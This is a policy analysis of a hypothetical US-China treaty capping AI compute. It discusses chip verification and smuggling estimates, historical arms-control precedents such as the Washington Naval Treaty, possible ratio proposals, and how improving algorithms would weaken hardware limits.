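The Megaspeed case involved comparing a company's purchases with the machines at its sites, much as treaty inspectors would. According to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia then cataloged servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's data centers. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37 percent of the imports. Epoch AI estimates that these GPUs amount to about 111,000 H100e, because most seem to be newer models.

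The gap does not show that the chips went to China, since some might have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, and no court has ruled on the matter. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips having been diverted to China. In September 2026, C4ADS reported that Megaspeed's complex ownership structure includes people who may have ties to China, but this is also suggestive evidence at most.

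This case is useful to inspectors because a simple comparison revealed a discrepancy far larger than any likely counting error, at a company that was buying openly from Nvidia. But the comparison could not show where the chips were.

### Would a treaty narrow the range?

Inspectors with access to records and sites could replace some of the guesses in the smuggling estimates with counts. They could check the serial numbers of the chips sellers shipped against the chips buyers can show them, rather than assume that 25 percent of diversion is discovered. They could also count restricted chips inside China instead of estimating how many sellers there are.

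Suppose Nvidia's records list 10 million chips, and owners and inspectors together account for 9.8 million. Then at most 200,000 are hidden worldwide, and some of those are probably scrap. By comparison, the current 90 percent interval for smuggling alone spans 1.3 million H100 equivalents. Inspectors would need cooperation from every country with many Nvidia chips to get such a result, and the method would not cover Huawei's chips.

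The Chinese government could also find and declare many of the smuggled chips, since selling them is legal inside China. It would have less reason to do so if the United States planned to seize the chips or punish their owners. If China declared 300,000 smuggled H100e, Epoch AI's estimate could not confirm that the declaration was complete, because its interval also includes a total five times as large.

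Access granted under a treaty would also help detect hidden compute. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting suspect sites, collecting records from the suppliers of other specialized data center equipment, and checking that declared buildings have no hidden rooms. These methods would be especially useful against sites too small to stand out in satellite images, since even a small data center needs equipment bought from a supplier.

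The most optimistic published figure comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group expects the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, mainly from the size of the big data centers and from sellers' customer records. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wrote some of the scenario, so his account is not independent. He describes the figure both as a share of all existing chips and as a share of China's. At the end of 2025, the missing 1.5 percent would have been about 300,000 H100e by the first reading and 30,000 by the second. The larger number is within the range of the smuggling estimates. To miss only 30,000, inspectors would have to do far better than anyone has so far.

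### The same hidden stock on each side

Whether a hidden stock changes the balance depends on which country has it. In this table, the United States declares 14.2 million H100e and China declares 2 million, a ratio of 7.1 to 1, and one of them has more than it declares.

| Hidden stock | Added to the US total | Added to China's total | True ratio if the US hides it | True ratio if China hides it |
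|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 0.07% | 0.5% | 7.1 to 1 | 7.1 to 1 |
| 100,000 H100e | 0.7% | 5% | 7.2 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| 660,000 H100e | 4.6% | 33% | 7.4 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| 1.6 million H100e | 11% | 80% | 7.9 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |

One hidden site of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out would barely change the ratio, even if it were China's. Many such sites would change it noticeably, and so would a hidden stock as large as Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips. China's total of about 2 million H100e already includes that estimate. If China left out every smuggled chip, it would declare about 1.3 million H100e, and its true stock would be about 50% larger than declared.

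For a secret AI project, the number of hidden chips matters more than the ratio. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on how quickly the secret project could improve its methods on its own and how much compute a given level of capability will require by then.

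China would have its own reason to worry about the count. If inspectors could verify each country's stock to within 1 percent, the uncertainty would be 20,000 H100e in China and 142,000 in the United States. The American uncertainty would equal 7 percent of China's declared stock, while the Chinese uncertainty would equal about 0.1 percent of the American total. Chinese negotiators could therefore reasonably ask for a more precise count of American chips than of their own, even though the United States would have more to fear from a hidden stock of any given size.

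## What ratio or ceiling could unequal powers accept?

Even with a perfect count of both countries' chips, the United States and China would have to agree on how many each may keep. They start far apart. If the United States has 14.2 million H100e and China has 2 million, the ratio is about 7 to 1, though other ways of counting put it anywhere from 3 to 1 to 13 to 1. Each of the simplest rules gives one of them a serious reason to refuse:

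| Rule | United States may hold | China may hold | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 14.2 million H100e | 2 million | China can never catch up |
| Parity at China's level | 2 million | 2 million | The United States has to give up 86 percent of its compute |
| Parity at the American level | 14.2 million | 14.2 million | The United States stands still while China grows sevenfold |
| Ratio of 7 to 1, after both stocks triple | 42.6 million | 6 million | The treaty makes China's inferiority official, and the gap triples |

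A freeze and a 7 to 1 ratio leave China with the same share of compute. A freeze is easier to defend at home because both governments make the same promise to add nothing. A ratio lets China keep building but puts in writing that the United States is entitled to seven times as much.

The United States has itself accepted a lower ceiling than its rival, as a temporary arrangement and with advantages elsewhere to make up for it. SALT I froze missile launchers in 1972 at numbers that favored the Soviet Union. Congress approved the freeze because it was to last only five years and the United States had more bombers and more warheads per missile. But Congress also passed an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking the president not to accept lower numbers in a future treaty. In 1974 the two countries agreed to an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers combined for each side.

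### The Washington Naval Treaty

The closest precedent for capping rivals' total stocks at unequal levels is the naval treaty that five countries signed in Washington in February 1922. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building expensive new battleships. The treaty capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers:

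| Country | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The navies would reach the capital ship totals gradually, as they replaced old ships. The treaty also defined the ton, counting a ship's weight with its crew, guns and ammunition but without fuel.

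Japan got 60 percent of the American allowance but had wanted 70, partly because Japanese planners believed that an attacking fleet needed about 50 percent more strength than the defender. An American fleet of 10 would have an advantage of 43 percent over a Japanese fleet of 7, which was too little, but 67 percent over a fleet of 6. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegation, so the American negotiators knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent and held out for it.

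In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without those bases, the American fleet would have trouble fighting near Japan, so Japan could defend itself with a smaller fleet. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, also thought his country could not afford a building race against the United States, so he was willing to accept a lower limit for Japan in a treaty that also limited the richer country.

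The United States gave up a future lead by canceling most of the capital ships it had under construction, whereas an American government today would have to limit a lead in AI compute that it already has.

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not cap the total number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. The navies soon began building cruisers as close to the size and gun limits as they could. The United States, Britain and Japan had to negotiate another treaty, in London in 1930, to cap their totals for these ships. A compute treaty that exempted gaming GPUs, small clusters or rented chips would similarly invite countries to build up their compute through the exemptions.

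In 1934 Japan demanded equal naval limits. The other powers refused, and Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required, so the limits ended in December 1936. R Street, a Washington think tank, treats this as a warning in its commentary *AI Dialogue with China*. The countries that kept to the treaty had planned their navies around limits their adversary no longer recognized, and R Street concludes that this favored the country willing to leave.

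That was true for a few years at most. The United States had far more industry than Japan and outbuilt it many times over during the Second World War. Under a compute treaty, too, the country that could add chips fastest after the limits ended would gain the most. For now that is the United States, which buys most of the chips made by the world's leading factories. American critics may therefore have less to fear from a Chinese withdrawal than the naval history suggests, at least until China can make advanced chips in large numbers.

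The treaty held for more than a decade, a long time by the standards of AI. But the three main navies were close enough in strength for 5 to 5 to 3 to be a plausible bargain. The weaker country would have to concede much more to accept a ratio of 7 to 1.

### Would China accept second place?

Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein think China will reject permanent second place, and that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat matters because China will compare any offer with what it expects to happen without a deal. It has little reason to accept a limit if it expects to buy or rent all the American compute it wants, but even an unequal limit might be an improvement if it expects to lose that access.

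The 1922 treaty supports both parts of this view. Japan accepted second place, partly because it expected to do worse in an open race, but it did not accept it permanently.

The best reply is that Washington may have less leverage than it appears. Lawder and Chiacu reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip supply. Threatening to withhold a chip that Beijing is already discouraging companies from buying would achieve little. The threat would have more force if it covered rented compute, which Chinese companies use heavily. China could also retaliate, and Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to keep Washington from fully committing to strict controls.

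American proposals have also offered China little so far. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. In his November follow-up, he wanted the United States to work with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly says that the main task for America and its allies is to avoid squandering their advantage. This would look to Beijing much like a freeze that China had to observe while the United States kept its lead and the export controls that protect it.

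*Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, recounts an exchange with a counterpart in Beijing about nuclear arms control. When the columnist reminded the counterpart that Washington and Moscow had gradually built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the counterpart answered that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark from an unnamed person is weak evidence of Chinese policy, but it shows how the US-Soviet precedent can sound to the Chinese side.

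### A tenfold lead as a condition for exports

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, has proposed a ratio that would not need China's consent. The United States would approve chip exports to China only while total American data center compute for AI was at least ten times China's. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a guest commentary, puts the current ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 and suggests a lower target of 8 or 9 to 1, so that American companies could sell more.

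Unlike the cap on H200 sales, this rule would depend on each country's total compute. It would therefore also depend on which chips officials counted as Chinese. With the American total held at 14.2 million H100e, the three counts of Chinese compute used earlier would leave this much room for exports:

| What counts as Chinese compute | Ratio | Exports allowed at 10 to 1 | Exports allowed at 8 to 1 |
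|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Chinese-made chips, 1.36 million H100e | 10.4 to 1 | 60,000 H100e | 415,000 H100e |
| The same, plus smuggled chips, 1.82 million | 7.8 to 1 | None | None |
| The same, plus rented chips abroad, 2.84 million | 5.0 to 1 | None | None |

Nvidia's ability to sell anything would depend on whether officials counted smuggled chips, and nobody knows the number of those to within a factor of five. Moolenaar proposes that American intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. AI Frontiers objects that a mistaken estimate would then govern a whole year of orders, and that its effects would outlast the correction because chips stay in service for several years. Chip companies would want a low estimate of China's stock, which would allow more sales, while supporters of tighter controls would want a high one.

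The larger problem is that the rule would control only exports. If Huawei's growing output pushed the ratio down to 8 to 1, Washington would stop sales, but the ratio could keep falling. For every million H100e that Chinese factories made, the United States would have to add 10 million to keep its tenfold lead, and the whole world added only about 13 million in 2025. A treaty could limit Chinese factories too, but China would have to sign it, and a 10 to 1 ratio would be worse for China than most estimates of the current ratio.

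Moolenaar's proposal is more useful as American policy in the absence of a treaty. It would also require the government to define and regularly estimate the number that treaty negotiators would need.

### Does AI have anything like tonnage?

Some critics reject counting altogether. R Street argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to its capability and a research program that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it.

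Both are good reasons not to limit models or research, but neither applies to chips. Negotiators measured navies by tonnage because it was roughly related to naval strength and ships were hard to hide, even though two ships of the same weight could differ in speed, armor, guns and crew skill. H100e has similar strengths and weaknesses. R Street would have a stronger argument if it said that the relationship between measure and strength is less stable for chips, because better software can make an old chip more useful much faster than better gunnery improved an old battleship.

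R Street also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated on a huge scale. That convention had no inspection system, and a weapons laboratory can be small and look like an ordinary one. A million AI chips would be harder to hide because they need about a gigawatt of power. The comparison fits a secret cluster of 10,000 chips better, since inspectors might miss it.

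Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further. In this paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that negotiators can count and cap. They regard it as a general-purpose technology, and the competition as one between industries over compute, factories, talent and energy. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, without any change that an inspector could see. (An end note explains that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument and that Dodge and Hochberg edited it.)

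The example shows why inspectors would struggle to police how a country uses its AI. A limit on total compute avoids this problem because it restricts chips regardless of their use. Dodge and Hochberg also write that ceilings cannot work for GPU-hours, one of the things countries compete over. But a ceiling on chips also limits chip-hours, because a chip can run for at most 8,760 hours a year. A country with 2 million chips, for example, has at most about 17.5 billion chip-hours a year.

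Dodge and Hochberg themselves propose that the United States unilaterally deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access. This depends on some of the same facts as a treaty, chiefly that advanced chips come from few suppliers and that officials can track them. Dodge and Hochberg concede that enforcement is leaky. However, denial can work without an exact count, since every chip withheld helps, and it does not require China's agreement. They cite estimates that American control over these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. If that is right, Washington also has a reason to trade some of this control for Chinese concessions while it still has value.

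Dodge and Hochberg's political objection is harder to answer. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty at home while Communist Party officials ignore it in China. Inspectors could check declared Chinese sites without relying on Chinese courts, but China could still hide a large stock of chips. Dodge and Hochberg also suspect that China favors AI arms control because it is behind and wants to slow everyone else. An equal ceiling would serve that purpose, but a freeze or a 7 to 1 ratio would keep China behind as long as it complied.

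### When a small lead could become permanent

Daley argues that parity cannot be the basis for restraint in AI if a lead might turn into a lasting monopoly, even though parity sounds like the fairest outcome and most later nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow were based on it. In the Cold War, a small departure from parity did not matter much because a few hundred extra warheads would not have let either side disarm the other. But a small lead in AI might be decisive if the leading country can use its systems to improve them faster.

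A formula that economists often use to study contests shows how much depends on this. Let A and B be the two countries' compute. The chance that A ends up permanently ahead is

Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

where m measures how strongly an advantage in compute turns into a lasting lead. Both values of m here are invented:

| Ratio of A to B | A's chance if m is 1 | A's chance if m is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
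| 1.1 to 1 | 52% | 72% |
| 7 to 1 | 88% | Almost 100% |

If m is 1, a country that starts at parity and hides 10 percent more compute gains very little, so parity could be stable. A country with a seventh of its rival's compute still has a one in eight chance of winning, and it might accept that in return for other benefits. If m is 10, hiding 10 percent raises a country's chance from 50 to 72 percent, and each government has to assume that the other is tempted. A country with a seventh of its rival's compute has almost no chance, so it would have little to lose by cheating. No ratio would then be both acceptable and stable by itself, so the agreement would also have to stop the contest, for instance by banning the kinds of training that could produce a runaway lead.

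Nobody knows the true value, and the American debate about export controls depends on the same uncertainty. Rhodium Group says the two sides disagree about whether AI that builds its own successors will give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect a decisive lead. Jensen Huang and others in the technology industry expect gradual effects and argue that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to supply itself. People who expect a decisive lead have the strongest reasons both to want an agreement and to distrust it.

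### How the ratio could move by 2030

Each government also has to guess what the ratio will be if it does not sign. Rhodium Group's December 2026 scenarios give a wide range for the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
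|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-making: Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls on remote access and smuggling, and no H200 licenses | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two is most likely. Recent American decisions lean toward strict controls. The November rule on remote access also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. On November 23, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, its list of buyers subject to special export restrictions.

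Under strict controls, China would have 20 percent as much compute as the United States in 2030 if its chip production succeeds, and 6 percent if it doesn't. Suppose the two governments could agree now to a 2030 ratio of 7 to 1, which would give China 14 percent. That equals China's average outcome without a deal if its factories have about a 60 percent chance of success. On compute alone, China does better by signing if it thinks the chance is lower, and the United States does better if it thinks the chance is higher. Both would therefore want the deal only if each were more pessimistic about its own prospects than its rival was.

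The United States and China currently both seem optimistic about their chances in the race. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, while Beijing is giving up American chips in the hope of replacing them with its own. Both therefore have a reason to wait. But a deal could also reduce the costs and dangers of the race for both. If those are large enough, the two could sign even if they agreed on each side's odds of winning.

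Under the deal-making policy, China would have no reason to accept 7 to 1, because it expects to do no worse than 5 to 1 without an agreement. This is the best evidence for Salib and Goldstein's approach. Strict controls widen the range of deals China might accept by making its worst outcome much worse. Salib and Goldstein also suggest that the United States would weaken its bargaining position if it first sold China the access it could have offered in a deal.

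The American position would be strongest around 2027, when strict controls have already opened a wide gap and nobody yet knows whether China's factories will succeed. China gains from waiting until it finds out. If it signed early and its factories then did well, it would be bound, like Japan in 1934, by a treaty that allowed it less than it could build.

A ratio that changed on a fixed schedule might reduce this problem, because the country in second place would know when it would catch up. As a hypothetical example, suppose the ratio starts at 7 to 1 in 2027, and the United States freezes its stock while China is allowed to add 12 percent a year. The ratio would fall to 5 to 1 by 2030, a figure that appears under both of Rhodium's policies, and the two countries would reach parity after about 17 years. If China could add 25 percent a year, the ratio would be 3.6 to 1 in 2030, with parity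 after about nine years. An American government would find it hard to defend this schedule to Congress, because it would be agreeing to give up its lead. But it might lose that lead anyway, and the agreement would set how many years it lasted.

### The diplomacy of 2026

American AI companies asked for a slowdown before either government did. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies first admit independent evaluators, that democratic countries then coordinate limits on the pace of AI, and that the United States and its allies finally try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. None of these steps would cap a country's chips. Hsiao (2026) notes in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Amodei conceded a verifiable limit between the United States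 and China might not be achievable.

Trump rejected the idea within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he also blamed "negative forces" for warning of things that would not happen. If Trump sees AI as a race with one winner, he has little reason to trade away a lead in compute. Xi spent the same weekend at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, promoting a Chinese-led network for open-source AI.

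At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi set up the dialogue on "super intelligence" and the channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. The White House wanted to keep the dialogue narrow. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). This is close to what R Street had recommended before the leaders' first summit of the year, in May, which was talks and crisis channels but no enforceable limits.

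The two presidents met again for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington tightened its rules on chips and rented compute. They agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions. That agreement concerns how armies use AI, so either country could keep it while doubling its stock of chips every year. Bessent said afterward that the H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy, so the meeting did not loosen American export limits.

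The Chinese account was more positive about cooperation but no more specific about hardware. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xi used that phrase much more broadly than arms control experts do, to describe a relationship that also covers trade and drug enforcement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the wider meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

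None of these accounts mentions a proposal to declare, count or cap AI chips. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng (2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that it was easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that quick results on farm trade could build trust. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main unfinished business there is a set of tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027.

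## How long would a hardware limit hold as chips and algorithms improve?

If two governments agreed in 2027 to cap the number of chips, the same number would do much more in 2032, because newer chips are faster and better algorithms get more out of any chip. Developers are also learning to use hardware that a treaty might miss, such as small clusters in many places. Drafters can account for faster chips by choosing the right unit for the limit, but nobody has a good way to account for better algorithms.

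### Better chips

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. A cap on the number of chips would therefore allow more compute over time. A country limited to 1 million chips could replace its H100s with B200s and own the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s. Under a cap of 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or the same amount measured in total processing performance (TPP), it could keep only about 440,000 B200s.

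More efficient chips also allow hidden sites to be smaller for the same computing power. But if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, any hidden stock consists of older chips, so hidden sites don't shrink.

### Effective compute

Algorithms are a different matter, because a better algorithm works on old chips too. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, describes effective compute as the compute used for training multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The same idea applies to a country's whole stock:

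effective compute = hardware capacity × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a freeze holds China at 2 million H100e and efficiency triples every year. After three years, its chips could do what 54 million H100e could have done at the start. That is roughly the projected world stock at the end of 2026.

"Algorithmic" is a loose label, since Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data. Some of the gain comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and used 3 percent of the compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but it does not by itself let anyone go beyond the best existing model. The 54 million figure therefore applies better to a country catching up than to one trying to push ahead.

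### How fast algorithms improve

The most cited estimate, from an earlier study that Ho led, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates are mostly higher, but they differ from each other by more than a factor of ten.

Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold a year rests on a simple equation. It assumes that a model's capability score is k × log(training compute) + b, where b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed score falls each year by a factor of

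e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which the researchers could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The three families gave estimates of 4, 5 and 20.

Aaron Scher, an author of the draft treaty, used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several benchmark scores, he tracked how the least training compute used to reach it fell over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and his weighted average was about 60-fold. One critic took the wide range of results for individual scores, from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, as a sign that the method was unreliable, and pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks. When Scher repeated the analysis without two models that the critic suspected of distorting it, the average dropped to 44-fold and the median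 stayed at 16-fold. Despite disagreeing about the method, the two made fairly similar forecasts for one capability level over the following year. Scher expected a 20-fold decline and the critic about 13-fold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead of comparing published models. They removed well-known improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The large gains came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer and from better balancing model size and training data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. The gains come to 2.1-fold a year since 2012 when extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level that the trend among notable models had reached by 2023, though the largest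 runs that year were bigger. For small runs, the total gain over those 11 years was less than 100-fold. The extrapolation is long, though, covering about five orders of magnitude by Ho's count.

Efficiency in running finished models matters too, since a country uses its chips for both training and running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers that this efficiency improves about threefold a year, based on the falling price of using open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

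| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's earlier study | Training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training, selected improvements, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | None given |
| Epoch AI | Training, by benchmark scores | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 20× (overall guess) | 2× to 200× |
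| *The Price of Progress* | Running models | 3× | None given |
| Ho | Training, best guess from all the evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Threefold a year is therefore a cautious figure for treaty planning, especially for a country that only wants to match an existing model.

### From 100,000 chips to 10,000

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100e today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will be about 33,000 next year and 11,000 the year after. It reaches 10,000 after 2.1 years, near the size at which outsiders begin to have trouble finding a site. The outcome depends heavily on the rate:

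| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10,000 H100e is enough | Time until 16 H100e is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 3.1 years | 12 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 8 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3.8 years |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 2.9 years |

The draft treaty exempts clusters of 16 H100e from monitoring. The table assumes that every run takes the same amount of time, so a cheater willing to wait longer could use fewer chips. It also assumes that progress continues at the same rate for small runs, which the results of Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

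Koopmanschap and Barten list four published proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size. The strictest sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and the two loosest at 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in a little over six years a 10²⁴ FLOP run could achieve what takes 10²⁷ FLOP today.

### Does this upset the balance between rivals?

These numbers are very bad for an agreement meant to prevent anyone from gaining a particular capability. An agreement meant to keep two rivals in balance is less fragile, because each government cares mainly about its strength relative to the other's. Scher and Thiergart note that if efficiency gains are widely available, whoever has the most compute may continue to have the most capable systems.

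Take 14.2 million H100e for the United States and 2 million for China, and suppose somebody discovers how to make training three times as efficient:

| Who has the new method | United States, effective | China, effective | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 14.2 million | 2 million | 7.1 to 1 |
| Both | 42.6 million | 6 million | 7.1 to 1 |
| Only China | 14.2 million | 6 million | 2.4 to 1 |
| Only the United States | 42.6 million | 2 million | 21 to 1 |

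If both countries have the method, the ratio still reflects their relative training capacity, as it did when they signed. If only China has it, the effect on training is the same as if China had hidden 4 million H100e, about six times Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled to China. Inspectors could count every chip in both countries correctly without detecting this advantage.

Harithas argues in a paper for CSIS that China has a strong incentive to look for such methods, because they would make American chip controls matter less. He also expects China to conceal major breakthroughs, so the United States might learn of them one or two years late. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a two-year lead would make them nine times as efficient, which would more than cancel a 7-to-1 American lead in chips. This account of Chinese strategy is speculative, and American companies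 also have secrets.

The historical evidence is mixed. The transformer was the largest single advance of the past decade, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 77-fold at the training scale typical of notable models in 2017. By either figure, a country that had kept the transformer to itself could have overcome a sevenfold disadvantage in chips, but Google published it. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, with less training compute. Ho considers this unsurprising if efficiency improves severalfold a year, particularly if DeepSeek used distillation. Secret leads seem to last months more often than years, but a few months may be enough in a fast race.

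Even when two countries use the same method, the one with more chips can benefit more. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so a developer with 30 times the compute got about four times the efficiency gain. If future advances follow this pattern, a fixed ratio of chips would protect the leader somewhat better than one would expect from the ratio alone.

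### Would a limit slow the research itself?

A freeze on hardware might also slow algorithmic progress. If the biggest advances pay off only in large training runs, researchers who cannot do larger runs will gain less from them and may never find out which ideas work at scale. Gundlach and colleagues list regulation among the limits on compute that could substantially slow progress for this reason. A literature review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

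But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past algorithms may have favored large runs because companies kept building larger ones. Under a lasting limit, researchers might learn to make much better use of small runs, as university labs already do. This would be worse for a treaty than progress that favors large runs, because it would help hidden clusters most.

AI systems that do research could speed up either kind of progress. METR (2026) finds many credible claims that AI is already accelerating algorithmic progress, but considers the size of the effect hard to determine. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a situation much like a hardware freeze, in which the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed while AI takes over more of the research. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI becomes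 able to do new research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't slow research down. AI must also come to need less compute to run, quickly enough that the fixed stock of chips can supply enough AI researchers.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return that must exceed 1, meaning that doubling all past research effort must more than double the result. He estimates the rate at 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52). Progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of his simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains to 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments and for training new models, so it probably overstates how easily progress would accelerate under a freeze. Still, treaty designers could not safely assume that a fixed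 stock of chips means slow progress.

### Scattered sites and uncovered chips

Training across several sites makes small hidden sites more useful, but it does not weaken a limit on total compute if inspectors have counted all the sites. A state with 10,000 hidden H100e would once have had to put them in one building to train a large model. With good enough methods, it could split them among 625 clusters of 16.

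That is still far beyond what anyone has demonstrated at the frontier. Google trained its largest Gemini model in several data centers, using groups of 4,096 chips. Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates of 12 to 19 such groups, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips. Google had very fast links between its sites, which a secret project might lack. Newer methods reduce the need for such links by having sites exchange results less often. *The Closing Window* notes that leading companies still publish research on these methods.

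The same paper suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the cluster size at which monitoring starts, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic that a distributed run produces. Lowering that size would bring inspectors into many more buildings, and a competent state might disguise the traffic.

Distributed training could also use chips that the treaty does not cover, such as gaming GPUs. Cryptocurrency miners have already shown that people can pool large amounts of scattered hardware, but Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large attempt to do this for AI. Harithas mentions the more distant possibility that China will invest in neuromorphic chips, which imitate the structure of the brain. A rating based on peak 8-bit arithmetic might be a poor measure of what such a chip could do.

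### Lowering the ceiling on a schedule

If efficiency triples every year, the parties could keep effective compute constant by cutting the number of chips to a third every year. A ceiling of 12 million H100e would fall to 4 million after one year, 1.3 million after two and about 150,000 after four. Owners would have to switch off or destroy working chips worth many billions of dollars. The owners might still serve as many customers as before, if the compute needed to run models also fell by two-thirds each year, but they would have to give up all growth.

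The schedule could easily be wrong. If the true rate of improvement were tenfold a year, effective compute would still more than triple every year. If it were twofold, each country would lose a third of its effective compute every year, which its companies would consider unjustified.

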